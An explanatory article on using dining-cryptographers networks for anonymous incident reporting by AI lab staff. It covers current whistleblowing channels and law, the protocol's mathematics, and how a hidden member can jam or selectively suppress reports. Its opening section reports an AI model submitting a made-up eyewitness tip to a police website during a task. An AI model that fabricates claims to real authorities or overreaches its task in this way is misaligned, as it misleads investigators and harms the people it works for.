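# Anonymous incident reporting by AI lab staff without a trusted recipient: dining-cryptographers channels and the risk of jamming

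## How do AI lab staff report incidents now, and whom must they trust?

A dining-cryptographers channel (DC-net) is a protocol that lets a group publish a message that must have come from one of its members, while nobody can tell which one. The cryptographer David Chaum devised it in the 1980s. Staff at an AI lab could in principle use such a channel to report safety incidents without leaving their names with a manager, a hotline or an outside body. A serious weakness of the basic design is that any one member can garble every message without being identified, which cryptographers call jamming. No AI lab has announced a channel of this kind, and there seems to be no published proposal for one. How useful it would be depends on how far staff can rely on the channels they already have.

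### A false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. Anthropic had set the model to think up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). The instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The tip was marked as spam, and no homicide detective received it.

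Anthropic then took 72 days to notice the false tip. According to the police statement in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the company found the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. Two days later it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of unwanted behavior and rates their real-world impact as minimal. That rating is fair for a tip nobody acted on. The police still called the two-month delay "unacceptable", and they had a point about who controlled the timing. The tip was in the city's records all summer, but only Anthropic could know what it was, and Anthropic decided whom to tell and when.

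In this case, the company reported on itself. An employee who had spotted the tip in July would have faced a different decision. An employee's incident report tells somebody able to act on it about something an AI system did, or something the lab did or neglected, that caused harm or could have. The employee can report internally, to a regulator (usually in confidence), or to the public, often through a journalist. Public whistleblowing harms the employee the most if the employer objects.

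Staff have reasons to hesitate before using any of these. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. It gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes, and outsiders have no good way to tell whose account is right.

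In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, whereas many of the dangers they feared were still legal. They asked for a "verifiably anonymous process" for reaching a company's board, regulators and an independent organization (quoted in *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*). The "verifiably" requirement is hard to meet because employees usually cannot check a company's promise of anonymity.

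### Channels inside the labs

Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), staff can report to a manager, human resources, the legal team or the Integrity Line, a hotline that takes anonymous reports around the clock. The version of January 12, 2026, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), gives AI safety concerns their own heading alongside misconduct. The company also tells employees that they may report to government agencies. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that supports insiders at AI companies, calls the new policy the most comprehensive among the frontier labs.

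Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for general concerns and an anonymous channel. The anonymous channel is for breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. It runs on NAVEX, a commercial reporting tool, and reports go to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, or to its president if they concern that officer. These details come from AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), which also notes that other kinds of misconduct fell under policies Anthropic had not made public. It is unclear whether a false police tip would count as a breach of the RSP. In December 2025, four of the six companies AIWI follows (Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral) had published no whistleblowing policy, or only fragments of one.

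Most insiders report internally first. According to figures AIWI cites from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays rewards for tips about financial misconduct, 75% of successful cases in 2021 began with an internal report, and 95% of the retaliation cases on record involved people who had first reported internally. The second figure does not measure an internal reporter's chance of retaliation. If most people report internally first, most victims of retaliation will have done so too, even if both routes are equally dangerous. Equal danger would put the second figure near 75%, so the gap suggests that internal reporting carries more risk. But the figures describe different groups of people, none of whom worked on AI safety as such, so they justify little more than caution.

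California's SB 53, whose whistleblower section FindLaw reproduces, requires every "large frontier developer" to provide "a reasonable internal process" for anonymous disclosures. The term covers, roughly, companies that train models using the most compute and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The company must send the reporter a monthly update on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures with its officers and directors, leaving out any whom the report accuses.

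The reporter must believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the state's rules for frontier developers. The law, as printed in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. A single false tip falls far below that threshold. Only staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents may use the channel to report catastrophic risks, though LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says the law most likely lets every employee use it to report violations of law.

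The statute does not set a technical standard for "anonymously" or say who should run the process. To apply the rule about accused officers, somebody has to open each report, work out whom it accuses and decide who else may see it. That person is a trusted recipient, meaning someone who collects reports and could reveal, alter or drop them.

### Regulators, Congress and outside services

SB 53 also lets covered employees use the California Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, and it bars companies from retaliating against them. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This protection is strong, but it applies after the harm is done, and an anonymous reporter who wants to use it will normally have to admit to writing the report.

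Federal law offers AI staff nothing comparable yet. Six senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on May 15, 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. On August 3, 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Later that month, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to improve the pending whistleblower proposals. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, find that the bill already has most of what a strong law needs. They would extend it to outside evaluators whom labs hire to test models, and to employees who report violations of state AI law.

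In the European Union, staff can write directly to the regulator. The AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models, opened a reporting tool in late November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies may use it (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page describes a secure inbox through which a person can send documents, follow the progress of a report and answer questions without giving a name. The office promises confidentiality and has written procedures to protect identities. Legal protection for the tool's users was not due to start until August 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. Members of the public have a separate form, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which requires a name and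 contact details.

An employee may also be unsure whether there is anything to report. Third Opinion, a service from AIWI, is meant for that stage. An insider asks a question without giving a name, and the service looks for independent experts who can answer it. The employee gets advice but still has to choose a channel for any report.

### Who could reveal or drop a report

Each of these channels puts someone between the reporter and the people who should hear the report. The table shows what that intermediary could do. A website ordinarily receives the network address of the reporter's device, which can be used to identify them, unless they use an anonymizing network such as Tor. The middle column therefore covers what operators could learn, and is not evidence that any of them keeps such records or would misuse them.

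| Channel | Who could learn the reporter's name or network address | Who could drop the report |
|---|---|---|
| Manager, human resources or legal team | The colleague who hears the report | The same colleague |
| OpenAI's Integrity Line | Whoever hosts the line; OpenAI's case handlers, if the text gives the author away | OpenAI's case handlers |
| Anthropic's channel for RSP breaches | NAVEX; the Responsible Scaling Officer, if the text gives the author away | The same officer, or the president |
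| Other internal processes under SB 53 | Whoever the lab picks to run the process | The same people, before the quarterly report to directors |
| California's hotline | The Attorney General's staff and the phone or web provider | The Attorney General's staff |
| EU AI Office tool | The AI Office and whoever hosts the tool | The AI Office |
| Third Opinion | The service's staff and web host | The service's staff, who choose the experts |
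| A journalist | The journalist and the services that carry the messages | The journalist or an editor |

Regulators and outside services have much less reason than an employer to expose a reporter, and Tor solves much of the address problem for a careful reporter. The problem in the last column is harder to fix, because a reporter who hears nothing back cannot easily tell whether the investigation is slow or someone has quietly closed the report.

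Employers sometimes try to identify anonymous whistleblowers. In 2016 the British bank Barclays received anonymous letters raising concerns about a senior recruit. Its chief executive, Jes Staley, tried to get the bank's security staff to find out who wrote one of them. They failed, and it helped the writer a good deal that nobody at the bank had a name on file. In 2018 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority fined Staley £642,430 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence, and New York's financial regulator fined the bank $15 million later that year. Barclays had a whistleblowing policy and close regulatory supervision, but neither prevented the attempt.

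### What a channel without a trusted recipient must provide

Doing away with the person in the middle means that the channel itself has to do that person's work. First of all it must make the sender untraceable, and not just to outsiders. The people who run the channel, those who read the report and anyone who records all the network traffic should be no better at guessing the author after watching the channel than they were before. (What an employer can learn by monitoring its own laptops is a separate problem.)

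Readers also need proof that the sender is on the staff. The Philadelphia form was open to the whole internet, and software used it to pose as a witness. An open page for AI incidents would attract similar hoaxes, and a lab could dismiss a true report as another one. A staff number would prove employment but reveal the sender's name. The channel therefore has to prove that the sender is on the staff without revealing anything else about them. Proof of employment doesn't establish that the report is true, since an employee can be mistaken or malicious, but it does show investigators that the claim comes from someone who could know.

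The report must also reach its readers unaltered and in reasonable time, and no single person should be able to hold it back. If every member of the group receives each report, no officer can suppress one unnoticed, and the company can answer in public, which would be one way to give the monthly updates that SB 53 requires. Delivery does not oblige anyone to act. Other designs, such as cryptographic escrows and newsroom submission systems, balance these demands differently.

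Hiding reporters from everyone makes it harder to stop jamming. A hotline operator who can see where messages come from can also block someone who floods the line with junk messages, but without an operator, that person is as well hidden as the reporter.

The members of a channel are all the people whose devices take part, whether or not they have anything to report. Most will never send a report, but their participation helps hide who does. An honest member follows the protocol and keeps its secrets. A corrupt member breaks the protocol or passes secrets to an adversary, such as a manager who wants to identify the reporter. These terms describe only conduct within the protocol, so an honest member can send a false report, and a corrupt member may be a blameless engineer whose laptop someone else controls.

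The anonymity set consists of the honest members who, as far as an observer can tell, could each have sent the message. Suppose 40 people take part, and 10 of them are corrupt and share what they know. The 10 know that none of them wrote the report, so the set has 30 people, and a random guess at the author has a 1 in 30 chance of being right. If the report describes a test that only three of those 30 saw, no protocol can keep the set from shrinking to three.

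Shared secret keys hide which member of the set sent the report. Each key is a long string of random bits known only to two members. Both mix the key into the data they submit, so any one submission looks like noise. When someone combines all the submissions, every key cancels out because it has gone in twice, and only the report is left. A member's anonymity therefore depends on the people who share keys with them. If all of those people are corrupt, the member has no anonymity, because they can pool their copies of the keys and remove the noise from the member's submission.

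## How can a group publish a report without anyone knowing who sent it?

*The Dining Cryptographers Problem* (Chaum, 1988) introduced keys that cancel through a story about three cryptographers at dinner. The waiter tells them that someone has arranged to pay the bill anonymously, either one of them or the US National Security Agency (NSA). They want to know whether the NSA paid, but if one of them did, they don't want to know which. Each pair of neighbors tosses a coin behind a menu, where only those two can see it. Each diner can then see two coins, and says aloud whether they landed the same way or differently. A diner who paid says the opposite of what they see. If none of them paid, the number of people who say "different" is always even, because each coin counts toward two diners' answers. An odd number means that one of the three paid.

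The same method works for any group, with bits instead of coins. Exclusive-or (XOR, written ⊕) combines two bits, giving 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The XOR of a longer list is 1 if the list has an odd number of 1s. A bit XORed with itself gives 0, so a bit that appears twice in a list cancels out.

In Chaum's general version, every pair of members shares a secret random bit, called a key. Each member announces the XOR of all the keys they hold, but a member who wants to send a 1 flips the result first. When someone XORs all the announcements, the keys cancel and only the flip remains. Only members' announcements are combined, so the flip must have come from a member.

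### Four staff and one report

Suppose four staff, A, B, C and D, hold six keys between them: AB = 1, AC = 0, AD = 1, BC = 1, BD = 0 and CD = 0.

| Member | Key bits held | Announcement with no report | Announcement if B reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR of all four | | 0 | 1 |

A now knows that someone has reported and wants to know who. A can remove AB, AC and AD from the other announcements but has never seen BC, BD or CD. Those three bits have eight possible combinations, all equally likely because the keys are random.

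| Who flipped | Values of BC, BD and CD that fit the announcements |
|---|---|
| B | 1, 0, 0 or 0, 1, 1 |
| C | 0, 0, 0 or 1, 1, 1 |
| D | 0, 0, 1 or 1, 1, 0 |

The two remaining combinations fit only if all three flipped. Exactly two combinations fit each suspect being the sender, so the announcements give A no reason to suspect one more than another. The same count holds for C and D, who each lack a different set of three keys.

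If A and C pool what they know, the only key they lack is BD. If that key is 0, B sent the report, and if it is 1, D did. A and C therefore know that the sender is B or D, but they can't tell which without help from one of those two. If D joins them, all three will know whether B sent the report.

### What colluders can learn

Chaum proved this by treating the members as points and the keys as lines between them. Removing every line whose key the colluders know leaves the honest members in one or more groups, each linked together by keys the colluders don't know. About each group, the colluders learn only whether an odd or even number of its members flipped (the parity). More computing power doesn't help them, because the announcements don't contain the information they need.

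Put more exactly, suppose a group has *m* members and *n* keys that the colluders don't know. Let *i* be a possible pattern of flips, with a 1 for each member who flipped, and let *a* be the group's announcements after the colluders have removed the keys they know. For every pattern *i* with the same parity as *a*,

P(*a* given *i*) = 2^(1 − *m*).

The right-hand side does not depend on *i*. Every pattern with the right parity would therefore produce these announcements with the same probability, so a colluder who thought B twice as likely as D to report still thinks so afterwards. Chaum proved this by counting the ways to set the keys. There are 2^*n*, and the announcements impose *m* conditions, one of which follows from the rest because the parities already agree. That leaves 2^(*n* − *m* + 1) settings for each pattern. In the example, A faces a group of three members with three unknown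 keys, so the formula gives two settings per suspect, as in the table.

Waidner's *Unconditional Sender and Recipient Untraceability in Spite of Active Attacks* gives a proof that is easier to picture. If B flipped, we can construct an equally likely case in which D flipped instead by reversing every key along a chain of unknown keys from B to D. Anyone in the middle of the chain holds two reversed keys, and the two reversals cancel. B and D each hold one reversed key, which offsets the change in who flipped. Every announcement therefore stays the same, so the colluders cannot tell the two cases apart.

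The argument works only if such a chain exists, so it matters who shares keys with whom. If every pair of members shares a key, colluders can isolate a member only if everyone else joins them, and then no protocol could protect that member. Shirali, Tefke and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey on Anonymous Communication Systems* that two honest members are enough to give each other cover. An outside observer also cannot tell whether a particular member is sending or idle.

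Sharing fewer keys can make reporters easier to identify. In a ring, each member shares one key with each of two neighbors, so 1,000 members need just 1,000 keys. But suppose A, B, C and D form a ring in that order, and the XOR of B's only two keys, AB and BC, is 0. If B announces 1, A and C can compare keys and see that B flipped the bit. Two neighbors can do this in a ring of any size, even if every other member is honest. Two colluders who sit further apart can still learn which of the two arcs between them a report came from. Chaum thought a ring might be enough where neighbors were unlikely to conspire, which is hard to guarantee in an office where managers assign the teams. He also described an arrangement in which everyone shares keys with a small core of members who have conflicting interests. It protects reporters unless the whole core colludes, and server-based versions build on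 the same idea.

### Long reports and durable keys

A written report is a long string of bits, so members use keys of the same length and treat each bit separately. Krasnova, Neikes and Schwabe, in *Footprint scheduling for Dining-Cryptographer networks*, give a six-bit example with three people. The sender's message is 010011, and the sender's keys are 111001 and 101001. The XOR of all three is 000011, which the sender announces. The other two people XOR their keys with a message of zeros and announce 101011 and 111011. The XOR of the three announcements is 010011, the sender's message.

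Members can safely use each stretch of key only once. If they reused keys, anyone could combine one member's two announcements to cancel the keys and see whether that member had sent something different the second time.

Chaum suggested that pairs of members toss coins in advance and keep identical copies of the results on optical disks. Storage is no longer a problem, since one 2,000-byte slot a day for a year uses 730 kilobytes of key per pair, or about 730 megabytes for someone with 999 partners. Getting every pair of colleagues to meet is much harder, so designers normally have each pair agree on a short secret. Both devices then stretch it with a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm whose output looks random to anyone without the secret.

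The devices can agree on the secret over an open network by Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which each device sends the other a public value and combines the value it receives with a private one. Zipnet, a prototype anonymous broadcast system, uses a common form of this exchange, X25519, and stretches the result with the cipher AES.

Generated keys are convenient, but as Waidner notes, they make anonymity conditional. Anyone who breaks the generator or the key exchange can trace senders, even years later. *QADR* (Vyas and Baier, 2025), a design for collecting data from large numbers of devices, assumes an adversary who records all the traffic now and waits for a quantum computer able to break the keys. A lab that kept its network logs could identify the author of a 2026 report in the same way, long after the incident.

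A large quantum computer would break Diffie–Hellman. The usual replacement is ML-KEM, a standard whose security rests on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some of these problems, found by its Claude model. CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, concludes in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack needs vastly more computation against ML-KEM than earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. As of December 5 there was no public record of anyone breaking encryption in actual use, according to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026). The generator also looks safe for now. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a new attack on AES, but only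 on a weakened form with fewer rounds of scrambling.

CIRG encourages hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics. Two members of a DC-net could mix an X25519 secret with an ML-KEM secret, so an attacker would have to break both.

As a further precaution, colleagues could also swap some truly random keys in person. Not every pair would need to meet, because Chaum's theorem requires only that unknown keys connect the honest members. If the swapped keys linked all 1,000 members in one network, an outsider who later broke every other key would still learn nothing about who sent a report. This would take at least 999 meetings, compared with 499,500 for every pair to meet. A few colluding members could split such a sparse network, so some spare links would be wise.

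### Choosing a reader and answering questions

Everyone who sees the announcements can read the result, which can be a problem if, for example, the report describes an unfixed security hole. To prevent this, the sender can encrypt the text with the public key of a chosen reader, such as a board member or a regulator. Chaum advised adding about a hundred random bits to the text before encrypting it, because otherwise a colleague who guessed the wording could encrypt the guess and check whether it matched the published message. The sender can also hide who the reader is if every recipient tries to decrypt every message.

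Encrypting a report so that only one person can read it gives that person part of a trusted recipient's power, because they can ignore it. But they can't pretend that nothing came, since all the members saw an unreadable message arrive in a particular round and can ask about it. If nothing happens, the author can send the text again unencrypted.

Investigators usually have questions, so the reporter can include a new public key in the report and sign later messages with the matching private key. The signatures prove that the messages come from the same author without revealing who that is. Chaum called such a key a digital pseudonym.

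Answering questions exposes the reporter to an attack that Waidner described. Someone who runs the network and controls the person asking the questions can send a question to half the members and nonsense to the other half. If an answer comes, the reporter is in the half that received the question. Repeating the test, with half the remaining suspects each time, finds one person among 1,000 in about ten exchanges. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that all members receive the same results. Waidner's remedy makes each new key depend on what its two holders have received so far. If they have received different things, their keys no longer cancel, and the channel produces noise instead of the reporter's reply.

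### When two people report at once

If two members send in the same slot, a collision occurs and the result is the XOR of their messages, which neither investigators nor colleagues can read. If each message is a single bit, the two flips cancel and the result is the same as if nobody had reported. Both senders can see that the result differs from what they sent, so each can wait a random number of rounds and try again.

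Reserving slots in advance wastes less time. In Chaum's scheme, a round starts with a short block of reservation bits, and anyone who wants to report flips one of them at random. The member who produced the first 1 in the result takes the first message slot, the member who produced the second 1 takes the second, and so on, without anyone else learning who holds which slot.

Suppose three people want to report and there are 100 positions to choose from. The second person avoids the first with probability 99/100, and the third avoids both with probability 98/100, so all three get separate slots about 97% of the time (0.99 × 0.98). In nearly all the remaining cases, two of them pick the same position. Their flips cancel, so they see a 0 instead of a 1 and try again in the next round, while the third person reports as planned. Once in 10,000 times, all three pick the same position. Three flips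 make a 1, so each believes the slot is theirs and the reports collide.

Avoiding collisions takes many more positions when more members make reservations. If all 1,000 members reserved a slot every round, as one of Chaum's defenses against deliberate disruption requires, even a million positions would leave a 39% chance of at least one collision. Waidner improves on this by adding numbers instead of combining bits. One holder of each key adds it and the other subtracts it, so the keys still cancel. The total at each position then shows how many people chose that position. Zero means free, one means reserved, and anything higher means a collision, which everybody can see. For 1,000 members, each position needs a ten-bit counter, so 100 positions take only 125 bytes.

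Krasnova and colleagues keep XOR but have each person mark a position with a random string, called a footprint, instead of a single bit. In their example, three people choose the same position and leave the footprints 011, 100 and 010. The result is 101, which matches none of their footprints, so all three know they have collided. Members repeat the process several times with new footprints, and those who collided drop out, try the same position again or move to an empty one, depending on a coin toss. Krasnova and colleagues suggest that 32 positions can serve up to 10,000 participants this way.

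Repetition can reduce privacy. Vyas and Baier, who use a similar method in which every participant reserves a slot, found that repeated attempts leak information by splitting the anonymity set into smaller groups. They accept the leak for the sake of speed and offer a slower method that avoids it. *Footprints* also leave a slot empty whenever a collision goes unresolved. *Anonymous broadcast with auction-based scheduling* addresses this by having each sender enter a request in several places at once, so that a request garbled in one place usually survives in another. This matters on a busy network, but a lab channel would carry no report in most rounds, so a plain reservation block with Waidner's counters would probably be enough.

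Reports also vary in length, so making every slot big enough for the longest report wastes space on shorter ones. Mödinger, Heß and Hauck (2021), in *Arbitrary Length k-Anonymous Dining-Cryptographers Communication*, solve this by running the protocol twice. In the first round, senders anonymously announce the lengths of their messages, choosing at random among twice as many slots as there are members. In the second, the group uses slots sized to fit those messages.

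### The cost of including everyone

If every pair of members shares a key, a group of *n* needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 keys. For 1,000 staff, that is 499,500 keys, and each person's device holds 999 of them. The devices can set these up automatically, which makes the large number easier to manage.

Traffic matters more. A report of 2,000 characters takes about 2,000 bytes. In each slot, every member has to announce a block of that length, even with nothing to report, and collect one from each of the 999 others. That comes to about 2 megabytes per member, or 2 gigabytes across the group, to deliver a page of text. *Pepper* (Li, Wang and Mi, 2026) notes that the total grows with the square of the membership, so 5,000 staff would need 50 gigabytes per slot. An AI lab can handle that a few times a day, especially if members skip the slots that nobody has reserved.

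Chaum showed how to reduce the traffic by passing a running total around a circle of devices. Each device adds its own block, and a second trip around the circle delivers the result to everyone. The circle is only a route for the data, and every pair can still share a key. A member then sends about 4 kilobytes per slot instead of collecting 2 megabytes. With a delay of a tenth of a second at each step, the two trips take a little over three minutes. But members no longer see each other's announcements directly, and any device in the circle can alter the total.

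Speed is unlikely to be the obstacle. Mödinger and colleagues tested their protocol for small groups over links with a 0.1-second delay and a capacity of 50 megabits per second. Their largest test took about 35 seconds with full protection against cheating, and a faster mode for ordinary conditions delivered a message in about half a second. A much slower channel would still be fast enough for incident reports, since someone may spend a week deciding whether to send one.

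Getting everyone to take part every time is harder. If one laptop is off, the 999 keys it shares with the others go in only once, so they don't cancel out and the whole group gets noise. Shirali and colleagues list this among the main obstacles to using DC-nets in practice. Many later designs have a few servers combine the announcements, which also makes total traffic grow in proportion to the number of members instead of its square.

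## How can one member jam the channel unseen?

A laptop that is off spoils a round by accident, but a saboteur, meaning a corrupt member who tries to block reports, can spoil one on purpose and stay hidden. In the example with four staff, when B reports, the honest announcements are 0, 1, 1 and 1, and their XOR is 1. If D announces 0 instead of 1, the XOR becomes 0 and B's report is lost.

The announcements do not identify D. By Chaum's theorem, when nobody reports, all eight patterns with an even number of 1s are equally likely, and 0, 1, 1, 0 is one of them. To A and C, this therefore looks like an ordinary quiet round. B can tell that someone else flipped a bit, because B's own flip did not show up in the result. But B has never seen AC, AD or CD, and can only list the values that fit the announcements.

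| Who else flipped | Values of AC, AD and CD that fit the announcements |
|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0 or 1, 1, 1 |
| C | 0, 1, 1 or 1, 0, 0 |
| D | 0, 1, 0 or 1, 0, 1 |

Two combinations fit each suspect, as when A was looking for the reporter, so the keys hide D as well as they hide B.

Waidner argued that every scheme with unconditional anonymity for senders has this weakness. If a report could appear without D's announcement, anyone who saw it would know that D had not sent it. The result must therefore depend on every member's announcement, so any member can spoil it. Waidner and Pfitzmann (1989) point out in *The Dining Cryptographers in the Disco* that each participant can disrupt the entire network untraceably and permanently. The group cannot exclude a saboteur it cannot find, and the saboteur can keep spoiling rounds with almost no effort.

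### Forms of jamming

With written reports, the simplest way to jam the channel is to announce random bits in every slot. If B's message is 010011 and D adds the random string 110100, everyone sees 100111. Golle and Juels (2004), in *Dining Cryptographers Revisited*, point out that a single player can ruin all the slots this way, and that the privacy guarantee makes the source impossible to trace. D knows the random string, so D can remove it and read the report. A manager working with D would then know the complaint, while the rest of the staff saw only noise. Encrypting the report for a chosen reader would hide its contents from D, but D could still spoil it.

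A saboteur can also clog the channel with messages that look valid. Chaum conceded in 1988 that "in a sense, this problem has no solution", since any participant can send continuously. Reservations alone don't prevent this. Suppose the group uses a block of 100 positions with Waidner's counters, and D adds 1 to every position. Any position that an honest member chooses now shows a collision, and D has reserved all the others. If each of 40 members had to make exactly one reservation, the counters would have to add up to 40, so the group would detect the excess but not who caused it. A saboteur who obeys the rule can take only one slot in 40, but can fill it with a false report that investigators have to check.

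If B has already reserved a slot, D can send random data in it without knowing whose slot it is. D can also attack the reservations themselves. In Chaum's single-bit version, when every member must make a reservation, the group repeats any block with the wrong number of 1s. Two saboteurs who always choose the same position can force a repeat every time, and Waidner and Pfitzmann note in their longer report that such a collision could have happened by chance. With 40 honest members and 1,600 positions, about 39% of blocks would contain a collision by chance. Ten failures in a row would happen by chance only about once in 13,000 tries, so the group would soon suspect sabotage. It would be harder to decide whom to punish if many saboteurs took turns. Waidner's counters avoid the problem, because two saboteurs who collide with each other waste only their own reservations.

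The crudest method is to stay silent, which has the same effect as a laptop that is off. Everyone can see that D sent nothing, but D can blame the Wi-Fi. Ruffing, Moreno-Sanchez and Kate (2017), in *P2P Mixing and Unlinkable Bitcoin Transactions*, distinguish this passive disruption from the active kind because an absent member may well be honest, and the others have no "smoking gun". Waidner and Pfitzmann make a similar point in their longer report about faulty equipment, which can produce wrong data as well as silence. They recommend treating a member's first simple disturbances as faults and eventually removing anyone who keeps causing them. They also suggest, perhaps not entirely seriously, giving members devices that everyone trusts, so that a device that looks smashed with a hammer counts against its owner.

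Finally, D can send different members different data. If D sends A the right announcement and C a wrong one, A can read the report and C cannot, and they may not agree that the round failed. *PriFi* (2017), a DC-net design for office networks, uses the term equivocation for sending people different data to identify the recipient of a message. Waidner's remedy for that attack ties new keys to what their holders have received. This protects anonymity but gives a saboteur another way to jam, because a single mismatch can spoil every later round until the group restarts with fresh keys. A shared bulletin board that shows everyone the same announcements would stop D from sending conflicting ones, although whoever runs the board might be able to show members different versions.

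### Spoiling only unwelcome reports

If every round fails, the staff will know something is wrong and use other channels, so a saboteur may prefer to let most messages through. *Proactively Accountable Anonymous Messaging in Verdict* (Corrigan-Gibbs, Wolinsky and Ford, 2012) warns that a member can jam a DC-net completely or selectively, and that infiltrators such as secret police may try to block senders they cannot unmask. At an AI lab, a manager's ally could let through complaints about parking and jam any report of a failed safety test. Because the channel would usually work, colleagues might mistake the occasional failure for an accidental collision.

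D can choose which reports to spoil just by announcing last. In the four-person example, A, B and C have announced 0, 1 and 1, and D's keys XOR to 1. D combines these and learns before anyone else that the result will be 1. With a written report, D's device can recover the whole text in the same way, check it for certain words and decide whether to announce the right data or noise. Waidner and Pfitzmann describe an attacker who receives everyone else's output first and disturbs all the obviously sensitive messages.

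D could even replace the report with a harmless text of the same length. If the true message is 010011 and D wants everyone to see 111000, D adds the XOR of the two, 101011. B would notice the substitution, but nobody else would have reason to suspect it.

Some network layouts make it easier to jam the channel unseen. In Chaum's circle of devices, the last device receives the combined announcements of all the others, so it can read the report before adding its own data. *A Survey on Routing in Anonymous Communication Protocols* (2016) notes that malicious members of such a ring can adapt their answers to those of other members to avoid detection.

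Chaum addressed this by making members commit to their announcements in advance. Each device first publishes a fingerprint of its announcement, computed with a one-way function so that nobody can recover the announcement from it. Once all the fingerprints are in, the devices publish the announcements, and anyone can check that they match. D now has to decide, before seeing what the others have sent, whether to send noise. D can still jam at random, but can no longer pick out unwelcome reports or replace them with chosen texts.

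The commitment has to cover a complete slot. Waidner and Pfitzmann point out that if members committed to one bit at a time, a saboteur might recognize a sensitive message from its opening bits and spoil the rest. They also want members to commit to a whole block of reservations at once, so that a saboteur can't wait to see which positions others have chosen and then choose the same ones to cause collisions.

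D can still choose which reports to jam. D can commit to the correct announcement, wait for the others to publish theirs, read the report and then refuse to publish, leaving the others with noise. In Waidner and Pfitzmann's protocol, a member who publishes nothing, or something that doesn't match the fingerprint, counts as an attacker and loses their place in the network. This is an improvement because D has to act under their own name. But a lab that removed people after one missed announcement would also lose many honest members with bad connections, and if it were more forgiving, D could claim that their laptop had crashed.

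### Why the group cannot simply open the keys

The obvious way to find the saboteur after a spoiled round is for all members to publish the keys they used in it. Anyone could then work out what each member should have announced and compare it with what they did announce. The devices would publish only the stretch of key for that round, not the short secret used to generate it, so other rounds would stay private. If nobody lied about a key, the comparison for the round in which B reported and D jammed would look like this:

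| Member | XOR of the member's keys | Actual announcement | Did they flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | No |
| B | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| C | 1 | 1 | No |
| D | 1 | 0 | Yes |

The keys clear A and C but expose both B and D. The group can't tell which of the two was the reporter from single bits, but it could from a written report, because removing B's keys would leave the text of the report and removing D's would leave noise. Everyone would then know who the saboteur was and who had written the report.

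A rule that the group must open the keys after every failure would therefore be dangerous. A manager who wanted to identify a reporter would need only one accomplice to spoil the report, because the group would then have to open the keys and expose the reporter. The accomplice would be caught too, but the manager might accept that. Waidner and Pfitzmann conclude that the group must not investigate a disturbed slot if someone might legitimately have tried to send a message in it.

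The group also can't rely on later test rounds in which nobody reports, because a clever saboteur would behave during the tests and start jamming again afterward. It needs rounds that are safe to open but that a saboteur can't tell from real ones. This is the idea behind decoy messages called traps.

Revealing the keys works well when the spoiled messages can be replaced. Ruffing and colleagues designed the DiceMix protocol for people who want to shuffle Bitcoin addresses so that nobody can link them to their owners. If a saboteur spoils a run, all the members reveal their secret keys for that run, find the culprit and start again without them. This destroys everyone's anonymity in the failed run, but it does no harm because the members throw away those addresses and generate new ones. An employee can't replace an incident report this way, because new wording would still describe the same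 incident, and colleagues who had seen the first version would know who wrote the second.

In *Dining Cryptographers are Practical*, Franck and van de Graaf (2014) call the original protocol impractical because a malicious participant is so hard to detect. That is fair for the basic design if even one member is determined to jam it, but the paper also proposes a way to make most saboteurs easier to find.

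### What jamming cannot do

D can destroy the message or read it, but jamming the round does not in itself reveal whether A, B or C sent it. B's announcement is the same whether or not D follows the protocol, and the keys that B shares with A and C still hide B's flip from D.

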